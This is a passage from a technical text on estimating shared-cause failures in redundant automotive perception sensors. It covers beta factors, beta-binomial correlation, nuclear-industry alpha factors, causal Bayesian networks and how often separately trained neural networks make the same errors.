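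An engineer without failure records can estimate β by scoring the design. An annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, contains tables for doing this (IEC, 2000). The engineer answers questions about the system, and more defences against shared causes give a lower β. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, of the train manufacturer Alstom and Mälardalen University, call the beta factor the de facto model and attribute this to its inclusion in the standard.

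The questions in BETAPLUS, a similar checklist, show what such a score measures. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, has two scoring columns. In one, channels on separate circuit boards earn up to 85 points, channels in separate rooms or buildings earn up to 95, and pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100.

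These questions make sense for hardware, which is also the subject of IEC's annex, but they are less useful for learned perception components. Two copies of one trained network could run in separate buildings and earn all 95 points for separation while making exactly the same mistakes.

### Why analysts want a default

A default value of β protects against causes that nobody has thought of. An analyst who overlooks glare and assumes independence underestimates the two cameras' joint misses by a factor of 32. If a company rule had required β = 0.05, the same analyst would have calculated about 27 joint misses in 100,000 encounters, about a third of the true number. The default also puts the burden of proof on any engineer who claims zero dependence, because the engineer must enter β = 0 and defend it. When an engineer just multiplies the two miss rates, the same claim is easy to overlook.

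Analysts of the nuclear records often disagree about what caused a failure, which is another reason not to rely on a list of causes. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the database's guidance. A pump fails in a humid room because a steam pipe has leaked and maintenance staff had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. The humidity, the leak and the unsealed cabinet all contributed, but the database accepts only one cause.

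Analysts also apply the codes inconsistently. In one event, they attributed the common-cause failure to a construction or installation error, but both of the individual failures in it to an inadequate procedure. Such inconsistencies do not affect an alpha factor calculated from all causes together, because it depends only on how many components failed.

A default can also be too pessimistic. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in common-cause modelling could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for joint failures, which could affect decisions. A fixed β also stays the same when a designer removes a shared cause. A team that replaces one of two cameras with a radar should be able to claim some benefit, but it can do so only if β depends on the design.

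### A correlation between sensors

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues apply the idea of a single number to the sensors of automated cars. Their measure of dependence is the correlation coefficient ρ between the errors of two sensors. If each sensor errs with probability p, this is

ρ = (P(both err) − p²) / (p − p²).

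It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sensors always err together. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p and rearranging gives

P(second errs, given that the first has erred) = ρ + (1 − ρ)p.

The last term is never larger than p, so when p is much smaller than ρ, the correlation is almost the same as the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has. In the glare example, the correlation is 0.157 and the conditional probability is 0.161. Even a correlation of 0.01 is not negligible for sensors that err once in 1,000 cases, because it means that the second errs in about one of every 91 cases in which the first does.

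For two sensors, ρ plays nearly the same role as β. With three, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all three err together, so Berk and colleagues need a further assumption. They use the beta-binomial model, which is named after the beta distribution, not the beta factor. The model assumes that the error probability q varies between occasions according to a beta distribution with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p). On each occasion, all the sensors share the same q and, given that q, err independently.

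This is the structure of the glare example, with a continuous range of unnamed conditions in place of "glare" and "no glare". Two-of-three voting fails with probability

3 × (average of q²) − 2 × (average of q³).

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the average of q² is about 1.1 in 100,000 and the average of q³ is about 0.023 in 100,000. The system therefore fails in about 3.25 of 100,000 cases, nearly eleven times the 0.3 expected under independence. A beta factor of 0.01 gives the same probability that a given pair fails, but different results for three sensors:

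| Failures per 100,000 cases, p = 0.001 | A given pair errs | At least two of three err | All three err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0001 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.01 | 1.10 | 3.25 | 0.023 |

Under the beta factor, more than three quarters of the joint failures involve all three sensors, so the pairs mostly fail on the same occasions. Under the beta-binomial model with these values, the pairs mostly fail on different occasions, so the voter fails more often. The models can disagree only to a limited extent about two-of-three voting, because the voter's failure probability always lies between one and three times that of a single pair. For a system that fails only if every sensor does, they differ here by a factor of more than 40. An analyst who measured only pairs could not tell which model was right.

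### Three identical sensors

Berk and colleagues apply their method to a synthetic case study that assumes the error rates and correlations. The simulated system takes a majority vote among three identical lidars or radars. Each sensor makes one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours and takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds. Because the beta-binomial formula fails numerically at very small correlations, they use a second formula for ρ below 0.01.

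If the sensors err independently, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour, or about one error in 270 trillion years. A correlation of only 0.00001 raises the rate by a factor of about seven million, to 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. If the sensors always err together, the system is no better than one sensor.

The factor of seven million partly reflects the choice of time step. Two sensors' errors count as joint only if they occur within the same 0.05 seconds, which would almost never happen if the sensors were independent. Berk and colleagues point out that an error in a single measurement typically does no harm, because driver-assistance systems react only to information that stays consistent over several measurements. If errors within the same second counted as joint and the correlation stayed at 0.00001, the factor would fall to about 360,000. Tiny correlations would still matter, but the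 size of their effect depends on how long an error lasts.

Berk and colleagues also reverse the calculation and ask how good each sensor must be if the whole system may err only once in 10 million hours. If the sensors were independent, each could err once every 20 hours, which would cut the test drive from 19 million hours to 40 hours. With a correlation of 0.0001, each sensor could err only about once in 3,000 hours. Berk and colleagues see redundancy as a possible way to make testing practical, but they acknowledge that someone would have to show that the correlation is low, which they expect to take more testing.

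The case study leaves out many differences between real systems. All three sensors have the same error rate, every pair has the same correlation, and misses, false alarms and position errors count as one kind of error. Neither the beta factor nor the beta-binomial model can represent sensors with opposite weaknesses, which might fail together less often than if their errors were independent.

### A number that changes with the route

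The most serious problem with a single number is that it depends on the mix of conditions, which can change. In the glare example, the ratio of joint misses to one camera's misses is 0.16 on a route where glare is present 2% of the time, but 0.058 for the same two cameras on a route where it is present 0.2% of the time. An engineer who measured the ratio on the first route and used it on the second would overestimate joint misses by a factor of 2.8, and one who did the reverse would underestimate them by the same factor, even after remeasuring each camera's miss rate on the new route.

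Mobileye's constant c is more stable in this comparison, rising only from 32 to 41. But when developers eliminate the misses outside glare, c rises from 32 to 50, while the ratio rises only from 0.16 to 0.2, which is the miss probability in glare. A single number can therefore be fairly stable under one kind of change and much less stable under another, and an analyst who doesn't know the causes can't tell which kind to expect.

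Nuclear records show the same mixing. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an overall α₂ of 0.0107, compared with 0.0347 for environmental causes and 0.0152 for design errors. The overall figure is in principle an average of the cause-specific ones, weighted by how many failures each cause produces. A plant with more environmental failures than usual should therefore have a higher α₂, even if its pumps are identical to those at other plants.

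The contrast is even greater for failures classed in the database as extreme environmental stress, such as those caused by debris clogging a plant's cooling-water intake. Wishart and colleagues put α₂ for these events at 0.219, more than ten times the figure for all causes. They argue that such failures are not random and that analysts should model them as consequences of the environmental event instead of including them in an alpha factor. Low sun and fog are much more like debris in an intake than like random wear, so the argument applies at least as strongly to perception.

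Separate alpha factors for each cause are a possible compromise, but they divide scarce data into even smaller groups. About a quarter of the entries in the cause-specific dataset have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues regard such values as undetermined and recommend leaving them out of future datasets. Ma and colleagues also prefer estimates by component type to estimates by cause, at least until the next update. The industry with the longest experience of these models therefore still has too few failures to divide reliably by cause.

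Extending the models to software is harder, because a program does not wear out and its failures depend on its inputs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022), Shorthill, Bao and colleagues adapt the beta factor to software in digital control systems and stress the need to identify software-specific attributes. The NRC has since asked the Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience can provide common-cause parameters for digital systems, and in 2026 Ma and colleagues described this work as unfinished. Both projects concern nuclear control systems, whose inputs are far more restricted than a camera's view of a street.

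Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor and binomial failure rate models in BMW's 2025 safety framework, but only as alternatives to their own method. They object that the models' parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. Where engineers can identify a shared cause, the framework recommends splitting the data by that cause and estimating the failure probabilities separately. Daniel Straub of the Technical University of Munich co-wrote both the framework and the 2017 paper on sensor correlations.

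A short calculation supports the objection. Suppose that a channel misses one object in 1,000 and that engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a second channel shares no more than 5% of its misses. They need about 60 misses by the first channel, none of them shared, which takes about 60,000 encounters. But 60,000 encounters without a joint miss would also show directly, without a beta factor, that the channels fail together no more than five times in 100,000. The method saves testing only when engineers can borrow β from other systems. Pumps in different plants may be similar enough for that, but it is much less clear that a value from one car's neural networks applies to another car's, or even to the same networks after retraining.

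## The case for modelling each shared cause as a parent node

Splitting failure data by cause, as BMW's framework recommends, gives an engineer part of what is needed to build a Bayesian network. The cause becomes a parent node, the components' misses become its children, and each part of the data fills one row of each child's probability table. For a route where glare is present 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the engineer changes only the probability of glare, and the calculated rate at which both cameras miss falls from 8.0 to 0.8 in 10,000.

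A parent node also lets the model reflect a repair's effect on joint misses. Suppose a sunshade halves each camera's probability of a miss in glare, which cuts each camera's overall miss rate by 40%. With a fixed beta factor, the calculated rate of joint misses would also fall by 40%. In the network it falls by 75%, because both cameras' miss probabilities are halved in the same condition.

### From fault tree to network

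Engineers who already have a fault tree do not need to start again. *Improving the analysis of dependable systems* (2001) shows how to map any fault tree directly onto a Bayesian network and obtain the usual results from it, such as the failure probability of the whole system. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, carry out the conversion for an industrial controller with three channels and two-of-three voting:

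1. Create a node without parents for each basic event. If the same event appears on several branches of the tree, create only one node for it.
2. Create a node for the output of each gate.
3. Draw arrows from the inputs of each gate to its output.
4. Fill in the tables so that each node fails with probability 1 when its gate's condition is met and with probability 0 otherwise.

The controller has a 22% probability of having failed after 400,000 hours of operation. An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from that failure. Each of the three processors has a 17.5% probability of having failed by then, which rises to 38% once the analyst learns that the controller is down.

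A shared cause enters the network when the conversion merges repeated events into one node. If an analyst has put glare on the branches of two cameras, the conversion produces one glare node with an arrow to each camera. The conversion can't add a connection that is missing from the tree. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, convert a fault tree for collisions in which an AND gate joins the failures of camera, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensor. Weather is a separate event that can lead to a collision by itself. They mention that bad weather may reduce sensor accuracy, but no branch of the tree connects weather to the sensors, so the five sensors still fail independently after the conversion.

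In a later case study, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) adds triggering conditions to a converted network. Given that the system has failed to detect an object, the probability of adverse weather is about 46%, and the probability of occlusion, where something hides part of the object, is about 59%. Dai names these as the most significant contributors. These figures indicate a strong influence only if the conditions are much rarer in ordinary driving, because a harmless condition present half the time will also be present in half of all failures.

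The main advantage of a converted network is that the analyst can replace the 0s and 1s in its tables with other probabilities. Portinale and Bobbio give the controller's two power supplies three states: working, dead and over-voltage. Each supply has an arrow to all three processors. In their example, a dead supply always stops a processor, while over-voltage damages it with probability 2/3. If one supply is in over-voltage and the other is working, at least two of the three processors fail with probability 20/27, or about 74%.

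If both supplies are in over-voltage, each processor fails with probability

1 − (1 − 2/3)(1 − 2/3) = 8/9.

This is a version of the "noisy-OR" gate, in which each cause independently has its own chance of producing the effect. Portinale and Bobbio believe a fault tree cannot represent such a dependence. Low sun affects cameras in much the same way as over-voltage affects processors.

A shared cause can also reduce a component's redundancy without breaking any of its parts. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives the example of two star sensors, which find a spacecraft's orientation from the positions of stars. Each sensor normally needs two of its four parts, but when a certain common cause is present, both sensors need three. If each part works with a probability of 90% (an illustrative figure) whether or not the common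 cause is present, the common cause raises a sensor's failure probability from 0.4% to 5.2%.

### An object that nobody foresaw

In perception, the parent is usually a property of the scene. In Gansch and Adee's camera example, it is the object in front of the camera, and 10% of encounters involve an object the developers did not foresee. For such an "unknown" object, their table assigns a probability of 0.7 to no output and 0.2 to cases where the classifier's performance is uncertain. (The row adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.) In this example, unknown objects account for about 63% of the cases in which the classifier reports nothing.

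Gansch and Adee include the extra state because the two kinds of ignorance need different remedies. More test images will help if the analysts are unsure how well the classifier recognises pedestrians, but if they have never thought of a certain kind of object, they have to study the roads more thoroughly and extend the model.

They also propose to use common parents to identify common causes, though they do not work out an example. Adding a second classifier with the same table is enough to show the effect. If the two classifiers are independent for any given kind of object, both report nothing in

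0.9 × 0.045² + 0.1 × 0.7² ≈ 5.1%

of encounters. Multiplying their overall rates would give only 1.2%. Unknown objects account for 96% of the cases in which both report nothing, so almost all the danger comes from the state about which the analysts know least. Like a beta factor, this state covers causes that nobody has listed, and someone has to estimate its probability.

### Two sensors in dense traffic

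Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, work through a larger example, using invented data that they believe closely reflect a possible real system. Two sensors, each with its own recognition software, feed a fusion step that combines their results. The first sensor's misses depend on the object's size and how much of it is hidden. The second sensor's depend on the distance to the object and traffic density. Traffic density also affects how much of the object is hidden, because other vehicles can block the view. It is therefore a shared cause of both sensors' misses.

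The published tables give the following miss probabilities:

| Traffic density | Share of encounters | First sensor misses | Second sensor misses | Both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 1.63% | 2.48% | 4.04 |
| Average | 30% | 1.47% | 0.45% | 0.66 |
| Low | 30% | 1.37% | 0.30% | 0.41 |
| All encounters | 100% | 1.50% | 1.22% | 1.93 |

If the sensors erred independently, both would miss 1.50% × 1.22% of objects, or about 1.83 in 10,000. The shared cause raises this rate by only 6%, compared with a 32-fold increase for the two cameras in glare.

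A shared parent matters only if both children respond strongly to it. From low to high traffic density, the second sensor's miss rate rises more than eightfold, but the first sensor's rises by only 19%. Traffic affects the first sensor only through occlusion. Dense traffic nearly triples the share of heavily hidden objects, from 5.4% to 15.4%, but most objects are still at least partly visible, and the sensor misses some of those too. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the covariance between the two miss probabilities is small because the first sensor's probability hardly varies. If the first sensor's misses rose in the same proportion as the second's while its overall miss rate stayed the same, both sensors would miss about 3.1 objects in 10,000, or 72% more than under independence.

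Dense traffic is also too common to produce a ratio as high as glare's. Even if both sensors missed objects only in dense traffic, and at a constant rate whenever it was dense, they would fail together just 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as often as independent sensors.

Gansch and colleagues compare the network with a fault tree of the same system. For each condition, they calculate the Birnbaum importance, which is the change in the system's miss probability per unit change in that condition's probability. For heavy occlusion, it is 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ in the tree and 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ in the network. They attribute the difference to traffic density. In the network, heavy occlusion is a sign of dense traffic, which also makes the second sensor worse, whereas occlusion and traffic density are independent events in the tree.

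The two models differ in more than the shared parent. The tree has strict gates, so the system can fail only when traffic is dense and the object is far away. Eliminating dense traffic would therefore eliminate all failures in the tree, but in the network it would reduce them by a factor of 3.59. The published importance figures imply that the system misses about 1.2 objects in 10,000 in the tree and 1.9 in the network. Without the arrow from traffic density to occlusion, the network would still give about 1.8, so most of the gap comes from the network's extra states and less rigid gates, and only a little from the shared cause.

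### Observing a condition and setting it

The direction of the arrows matters little for calculating how often failures coincide, because a network with an arrow from luminance to misses and one with the arrow reversed can describe the same data equally well. Direction becomes important when an engineer wants to predict the effect of changing the system.

An intervention sets a quantity to a value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). To calculate its effect, the analyst deletes all arrows that lead into X, gives X the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A causal Bayesian network is a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, which makes this calculation meaningful.

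Gansch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a camera whose misses depend on weather and on luminance, the brightness of the object. Weather also affects luminance. An engineer who observes high luminance learns something about the weather, because 82.5% of the bright cases occur in sunshine, compared with 60% of all cases. An engineer who makes an image brighter does not change the weather. The two calculations are

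P(miss | high) = Σ P(weather | high) × P(miss | high, weather)

P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | high, weather),

where Σ means adding up the results for sun, rain and snow. The paper's tables give these miss rates:

| Luminance | When observed | When set from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

High luminance is correlated with the fewest misses, even though it causes the most. Suppose that an engineer adds a step that adjusts the brightness of images before the camera's software analyses them. The overall miss rate rises from 5.5% to 5.66% if the engineer relies on the correlation and shifts images towards high brightness. It falls to 5.39% if the engineer instead uses the causal calculation and shifts 10% of the dark images and 40% of the bright ones to medium brightness. These changes are small, and the numbers are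 again invented.

The correlation is still the right basis for some decisions, such as where and when a car may drive. A car that operated only when luminance was high would miss 4.8% of objects, since it would mostly drive in sunshine. Such a restriction selects among existing conditions, whereas correcting an image changes one condition without changing the others.

The same distinction applies to occlusion in the example with two sensors. The system's miss probability is 5.8 in 10,000 when an analyst observes that an object is heavily hidden, but 3.7 in 10,000 when the analyst sets occlusion to heavy and leaves the mix of traffic and object sizes unchanged. The first figure is higher because heavily hidden objects are more often small and more often in dense traffic. The Birnbaum importance of 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ includes this association. The corresponding causal difference is only about 2.2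 × 10⁻⁴, which is also lower than the fault tree's figure.

Gansch and colleagues therefore propose causal versions of the usual importance measures. The relative causal effect is the system's miss probability when a harmful condition is set by intervention, divided by its miss probability when a reference condition is set the same way. It is 9.64 for dense traffic, 5.36 for distant objects, 3.95 for heavy occlusion and 2.66 for small objects. This measure does not account for how common each condition is, so they add a second, the interventional risk reduction worth, which is the factor by which misses would fall if the reference condition always held. This factor is 4.64 for traffic density but only 1.14 for object size, which makes small objects a poor target for lowering the overall miss rate.

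For occlusion, the factor is 1.97 by intervention and 2.49 by observation. If a new camera position prevented all occlusion, misses would fall by about half, but a team that relied on the observed figure would expect them to fall by 60%.

#### Effects along one path

Traffic density affects the fusion step through both occlusion and the second sensor, and a designer may want to know which route matters more. A path-specific effect measures the influence through one route alone. To find the effect through the second sensor, the analyst sets traffic to dense for that sensor and to light for occlusion, then compares the result with the result when traffic is light for both.

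Changing traffic from light to dense along both causal paths raises the system's misses by about 3.5 in 10,000. The path through the second sensor produces 82% of this increase by itself, and the path through occlusion and the first sensor produces 2%. The remaining 15% or so appears only when traffic is dense along both paths, because the fusion step rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. This remainder is traffic density's contribution as a common cause, and it would be zero if traffic affected only one sensor. The path-specific effects thus agree with the small difference between 1.93 and 1.83 joint misses in 10,000.

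A designer could conclude that making the second sensor more robust to dense traffic is better than reducing the dependence between the sensors. No road test can check this calculation directly, because traffic can't be dense for one sensor and light for the other. The result depends on the model's arrows and tables.

#### Two conditions at once

Some conditions are much worse together than apart. Gansch and colleagues set two conditions at a time and compare the result with both in their reference states. Heavy occlusion in dense traffic raises the system's miss probability by a factor of 32, from about 0.24 to 7.6 in 10,000. Heavy occlusion in light traffic raises it about fourfold, and dense traffic without occlusion about eightfold. The two effects multiply because each condition mainly weakens a different sensor, and the fused system misses only when both sensors do.

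Small objects in dense traffic raise misses 26-fold, also by weakening both sensors. Heavy occlusion of a small object affects only the first sensor and raises misses 9.7-fold. Gansch and colleagues conclude that pairs of conditions acting on one sensor rank relatively low, but one exception in their results is a distant object in dense traffic, which raises misses 23-fold. This is mainly because the second sensor then misses 6.4% of objects, 20 times its rate for close objects in light traffic. Distance combined with heavy occlusion affects both sensors but raises misses only 20-fold. A designer who looked only for conditions that affect both sensors would overlook the combination of distance and dense traffic.

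Searching through pairs resembles searching a fault tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the system to fail. But the network ranks pairs by how much they raise the probability of failure, even when no pair makes failure certain.

### Large tables, expert judgement and missing parents

The most practical objection to parent nodes is that a node's probability table grows quickly as parents are added, because its number of rows is the product of the parents' numbers of states. The network of Gansch and colleagues has only seven nodes and needs 42 probabilities. The first sensor's table has nine rows, one for each combination of three object sizes and three degrees of occlusion. With five parents of three states each, it would have 243 rows, and with ten it would have 59,049. Many of these combinations would hardly ever occur in a test, so their rows would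 be hard to fill from data.

An intermediate node can keep tables small. In the example, traffic density affects the first sensor only through occlusion. If traffic density also had a direct arrow to the sensor, the sensor's table would need 27 rows instead of nine. Omitting that arrow is justified only if traffic density has no other effect on the sensor.

The noisy-OR gate saves more, since ten yes-or-no causes require 1,024 rows in an ordinary table but only ten numbers in the gate, or 11 if the effect can also occur when every cause is absent. The gate assumes that the causes act independently, and the invented data violate this assumption. The second sensor misses 0.8% of close objects in dense traffic and 0.24% of distant objects in light traffic. A noisy-OR gate based on these cases would give a miss rate of at most about 0.8% for distant objects in dense traffic, whereas the table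 has 6.4%, so the gate would understate the miss rate for the most dangerous combination by a factor of eight.

Engineers can also leave out parents that have little influence. Werling and colleagues describe how engineers using BMW's framework test candidate factors on a track before adding them to the network. The engineers set each factor to a low or a high level and measure, for instance, the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. In a simulated example with four factors, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time identified two influential ones. With 96 runs covering all 16 combinations, the engineers would also find a third, the orientation of the other vehicle. The first series missed it because orientation has no effect when the automated car is slow, and the car was slow in every run that varied orientation.

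Werling and colleagues make an exception for a weak factor that affects several redundant channels, keeping it in the network because it could still influence the overall risk. Otherwise, an engineer who examined one sensor at a time might discard the factors that make sensors fail together. The arrow from traffic density to occlusion looks like such a case. Its effect on joint misses turned out to be small, but nobody could have known that before calculating it.

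A formula can replace a probability table. The track experiments yield a regression equation that predicts detection distance from the factors and their combinations, so a continuous quantity such as speed doesn't have to be divided into a few states. Gansch and Adee point to techniques in which experts describe a general relation between ordered states, such as low, medium and high, instead of giving a probability for every row.

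Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object more broadly in *CUBICS* that a network capturing all the relevant dependencies in a system is particularly difficult to build and maintain, and prone to modelling errors. They instead estimate each component's performance separately in each situation, defined by conditions such as weather and time of day. When they applied this method to an object detector and a public set of driving images, the detector's estimated probability of finding a person was 65% on clear days, 58% on rainy nights and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, although the last figure is based on only 22 people.

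Splitting the data by situation left the detector's overall rate at 65.3%, because the overall rate is the average over all situations. The split matters for redundancy when an engineer combines two components, which Herd and colleagues leave to future work. If two detectors used the same list of situations, an engineer could multiply their miss probabilities within each situation and add up the results. The situation would then be a shared parent node. The proposal therefore avoids one large network but still needs shared parents.

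BMW's framework handles the problem of size differently. Its engineers build a separate network for each hazardous situation, such as a partly blocked lane, and can reuse parts of one network in another. Werling and colleagues report that the framework supported the regulatory approval of BMW's system, so networks of this kind are practical at least for motorway traffic jams. The networks also include effects outside perception. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance, so an analyst who treats the two effects as independent would underestimate the risk of a collision.

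#### Who draws the arrows

Experts usually decide which arrows to draw, and they may be wrong. Gansch and colleagues still prefer to get the structure from experts and the probabilities from data, because experts can argue for a causal mechanism but their numerical estimates are prone to bias. Reyes Duran, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Ground Vehicle Optical Systems*, show the results that expert estimates can produce. They derived a network for a vehicle with lidar and two cameras from fault trees and used their best estimates for the probabilities. In their model, the probability of injuring a pedestrian is 6.29%, and it is still 3.82% when there is evidence that every component works. They acknowledge that these values are relatively high and interpret them as an allowance for unidentified defects.

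Mistakes in the structure are harder to see. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) explain in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* that an arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, whereas a missing arrow means that there is none. A reviewer should therefore spend as much time on the unconnected pairs of nodes as on the connected ones. The effect of wrongly omitting an arrow varies enormously. Omitting the arrow from traffic density to occlusion reduces the calculated joint misses by less than 6%, but connecting glare to only one of the two cameras would reduce them by a factor of about 32.

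#### What a missing parent leaves behind

The most serious objection is that the analyst may overlook a shared cause. Two cameras' misses then remain correlated within the rows of the table, and the calculated risk is too low. In principle, test data can reveal this correlation, but only if the tests contain enough joint failures.

Koopmann and colleagues draw a dashed double arrow between two quantities when unknown background factors may influence both, but the arrow does not show how strong that influence might be. Portinale and Bobbio use a "leak" probability, the probability that the system fails even when every modelled component works. They describe it as a way to account for a common cause that the model leaves out, and set it at 1 in 10,000 in their example. In the example with dense traffic, a leak of that size would raise the system's miss probability from 1.9 to 2.9 in 10,000,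 a far larger change than the shared parent causes.

Choosing the size of a leak takes as much judgement as choosing a default beta factor, but an analyst can combine the two approaches by applying the beta factor only to the misses that the known causes do not explain. In the glare example, suppose that 5% of the misses outside glare have some unknown cause that affects both cameras. This adds about 0.5 joint misses in 10,000 encounters to the 8.0 that the network already gives. An error in β then has less effect on the total. If β were really 10% instead of 5%, the total would rise from about 8.5 to 9.0 in 10,000, whereas an estimate based on β alone would double.

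## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

An analyst can list glare or dense traffic as a parent node because both are visible on the road, but other shared causes arise before a learned perception component is installed in a car. If two teams train their networks on images that lack the same kind of object, both networks may misclassify that object even in perfect weather with clean lenses, and the sensor logs will contain no evidence of the reason.

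Experiments have consistently found that separately trained models share more errors than they would by chance. The size of the overlap varies widely, as does the effect of methods for reducing it.

### How training gives two models the same weakness

The simplest cause is a gap in the training data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht et al., 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Many datasets contain no scooter riders, so a network trained on them will generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, the known category that best fits an upright human figure. Two networks trained on entirely different images would both make this mistake if all the images were collected before scooters arrived. Both would then lead the car to predict walking pace for a rider moving at 20 km/h.

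Random mistakes in labelling training images are spread over many kinds of object, and a network mostly learns to ignore them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because separately trained networks can learn the same ones. If one contractor labels people in wheelchairs as vehicles for both teams, both networks learn to do the same. An ambiguous labelling rule can have this effect too, once the annotators settle on a habit such as leaving out people behind glass. The test images are usually labelled the same way, so the evaluation counts both networks' wrong answers as correct and never records the joint failure.

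Most teams start with a network that someone else has trained on a large, general collection of images, and continue training it on images of roads. The pretrained layers turn an image into a list of features, and the later layers receive only those features. If the features for a grey coat and a concrete wall are nearly identical, two teams that keep the same pretrained layers will both find it hard to train their networks to tell the coat from the wall, however different their road images are.

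Networks with similar architectures (arrangements of layers) can discard the same information. Many networks shrink the camera image before analysing it, which can leave a distant pedestrian only a few pixels high. Two networks that shrink the image to the same size tend to miss the same distant pedestrians.

Training tools can also cause shared errors even when the images and labels are correct. Developers often mirror training images at random to add variety. A tool that mirrors a "turn left" sign but keeps its label teaches a network that both arrows mean left, and every team that uses this setting gets the same error. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) lists the implementation of the learning algorithm and wrong labels among the causes of unreliable output.

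A gap in the training data, such as a shortage of scooters, is present on every trip, whereas glare comes and goes between encounters. The car meets a scooter only on some trips, so the useful parent node is a property of the scene, such as the type of object. The training data determine how strongly each network's misses depend on that property.

### Error consistency

Two accurate classifiers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the agreement that remains after subtracting what chance would produce. They call it error consistency:

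κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two classifiers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Error consistency is 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they tend to err on different images.

Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 100 of 1,000 images, and both misclassify the same 55 images. The classifiers disagree on 45 + 45 = 90 images, so the observed agreement is 0.91. Independent classifiers would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The error consistency is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

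When both classifiers have the same error rate, as here, error consistency equals the correlation coefficient that Berk and colleagues use for sensors. The same consistency therefore increases joint errors by a larger factor when errors are rare. At an error rate of 10%, a consistency of 0.5 makes joint errors 5.5 times as common as they would be if the classifiers erred independently, compared with about 500 times at an error rate of one in 1,000.

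### Separate data and separate training aims

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested redundancy most directly, in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?* They trained pairs of small neural networks on two standard collections: EMNIST, which has handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which has small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The two networks in a pair trained on either the same images or separate halves of the collection. They also had either the same or different numbers of layers, and either the same or different methods of setting their starting weights.

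The number of layers and the starting method changed the correlation between errors by about 0.01 at most. Separate training images lowered it clearly:

| | Same training images | Separate training images |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: correlation of errors | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Letters: average error of one network | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| Letters: both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Photographs: correlation of errors | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |
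| Photographs: average error of one network | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| Photographs: both networks wrong | 22.5% | 26.1% |

The rows for joint errors can be calculated from the other two if both networks in a pair are equally accurate. They make separate training data look like a much weaker remedy than the correlations do. With separate data, the rate of joint errors barely changed for letters and rose for photographs. The correlation fell mainly because each network made more errors of its own, even though every network in the comparison was trained on half of the available images.

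Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether the networks' uncertainty explains the overlap. If it did, the networks' errors would be independent on images they were equally unsure about, just as the two cameras' misses are independent once the analyst knows whether there is glare. The researchers sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. For pairs that differed in all three respects, the correlation was still about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and almost 1 in the most confident group. When these networks were confidently wrong, they were nearly always wrong together, so a monitor that reacts to low confidence would miss the most strongly shared errors. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mislabelled test images, which would produce the same pattern.

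Another remedy is to train the networks to differ. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that grows when one network assigns a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

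Five ordinary networks, each about 91% accurate, all misread the same letter about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen about six times in a million.

Redundancy does little to reduce testing at these correlations. On the chapter's most favourable assumptions, engineers would need 1.5 trillion labelled video frames to show directly that a perception system is safe enough, and two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 would limit the reduction to a factor of about 100, and a correlation of 0.58 would limit it to a factor of less than two.

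The networks in this study are tiny by current standards and make far more errors than any component in a car should. The result shows that a developer can't assume that separately trained models make independent errors, but there is no particular reason to expect the value 0.58 to hold for a pedestrian detector.

### Networks that find the same images hard

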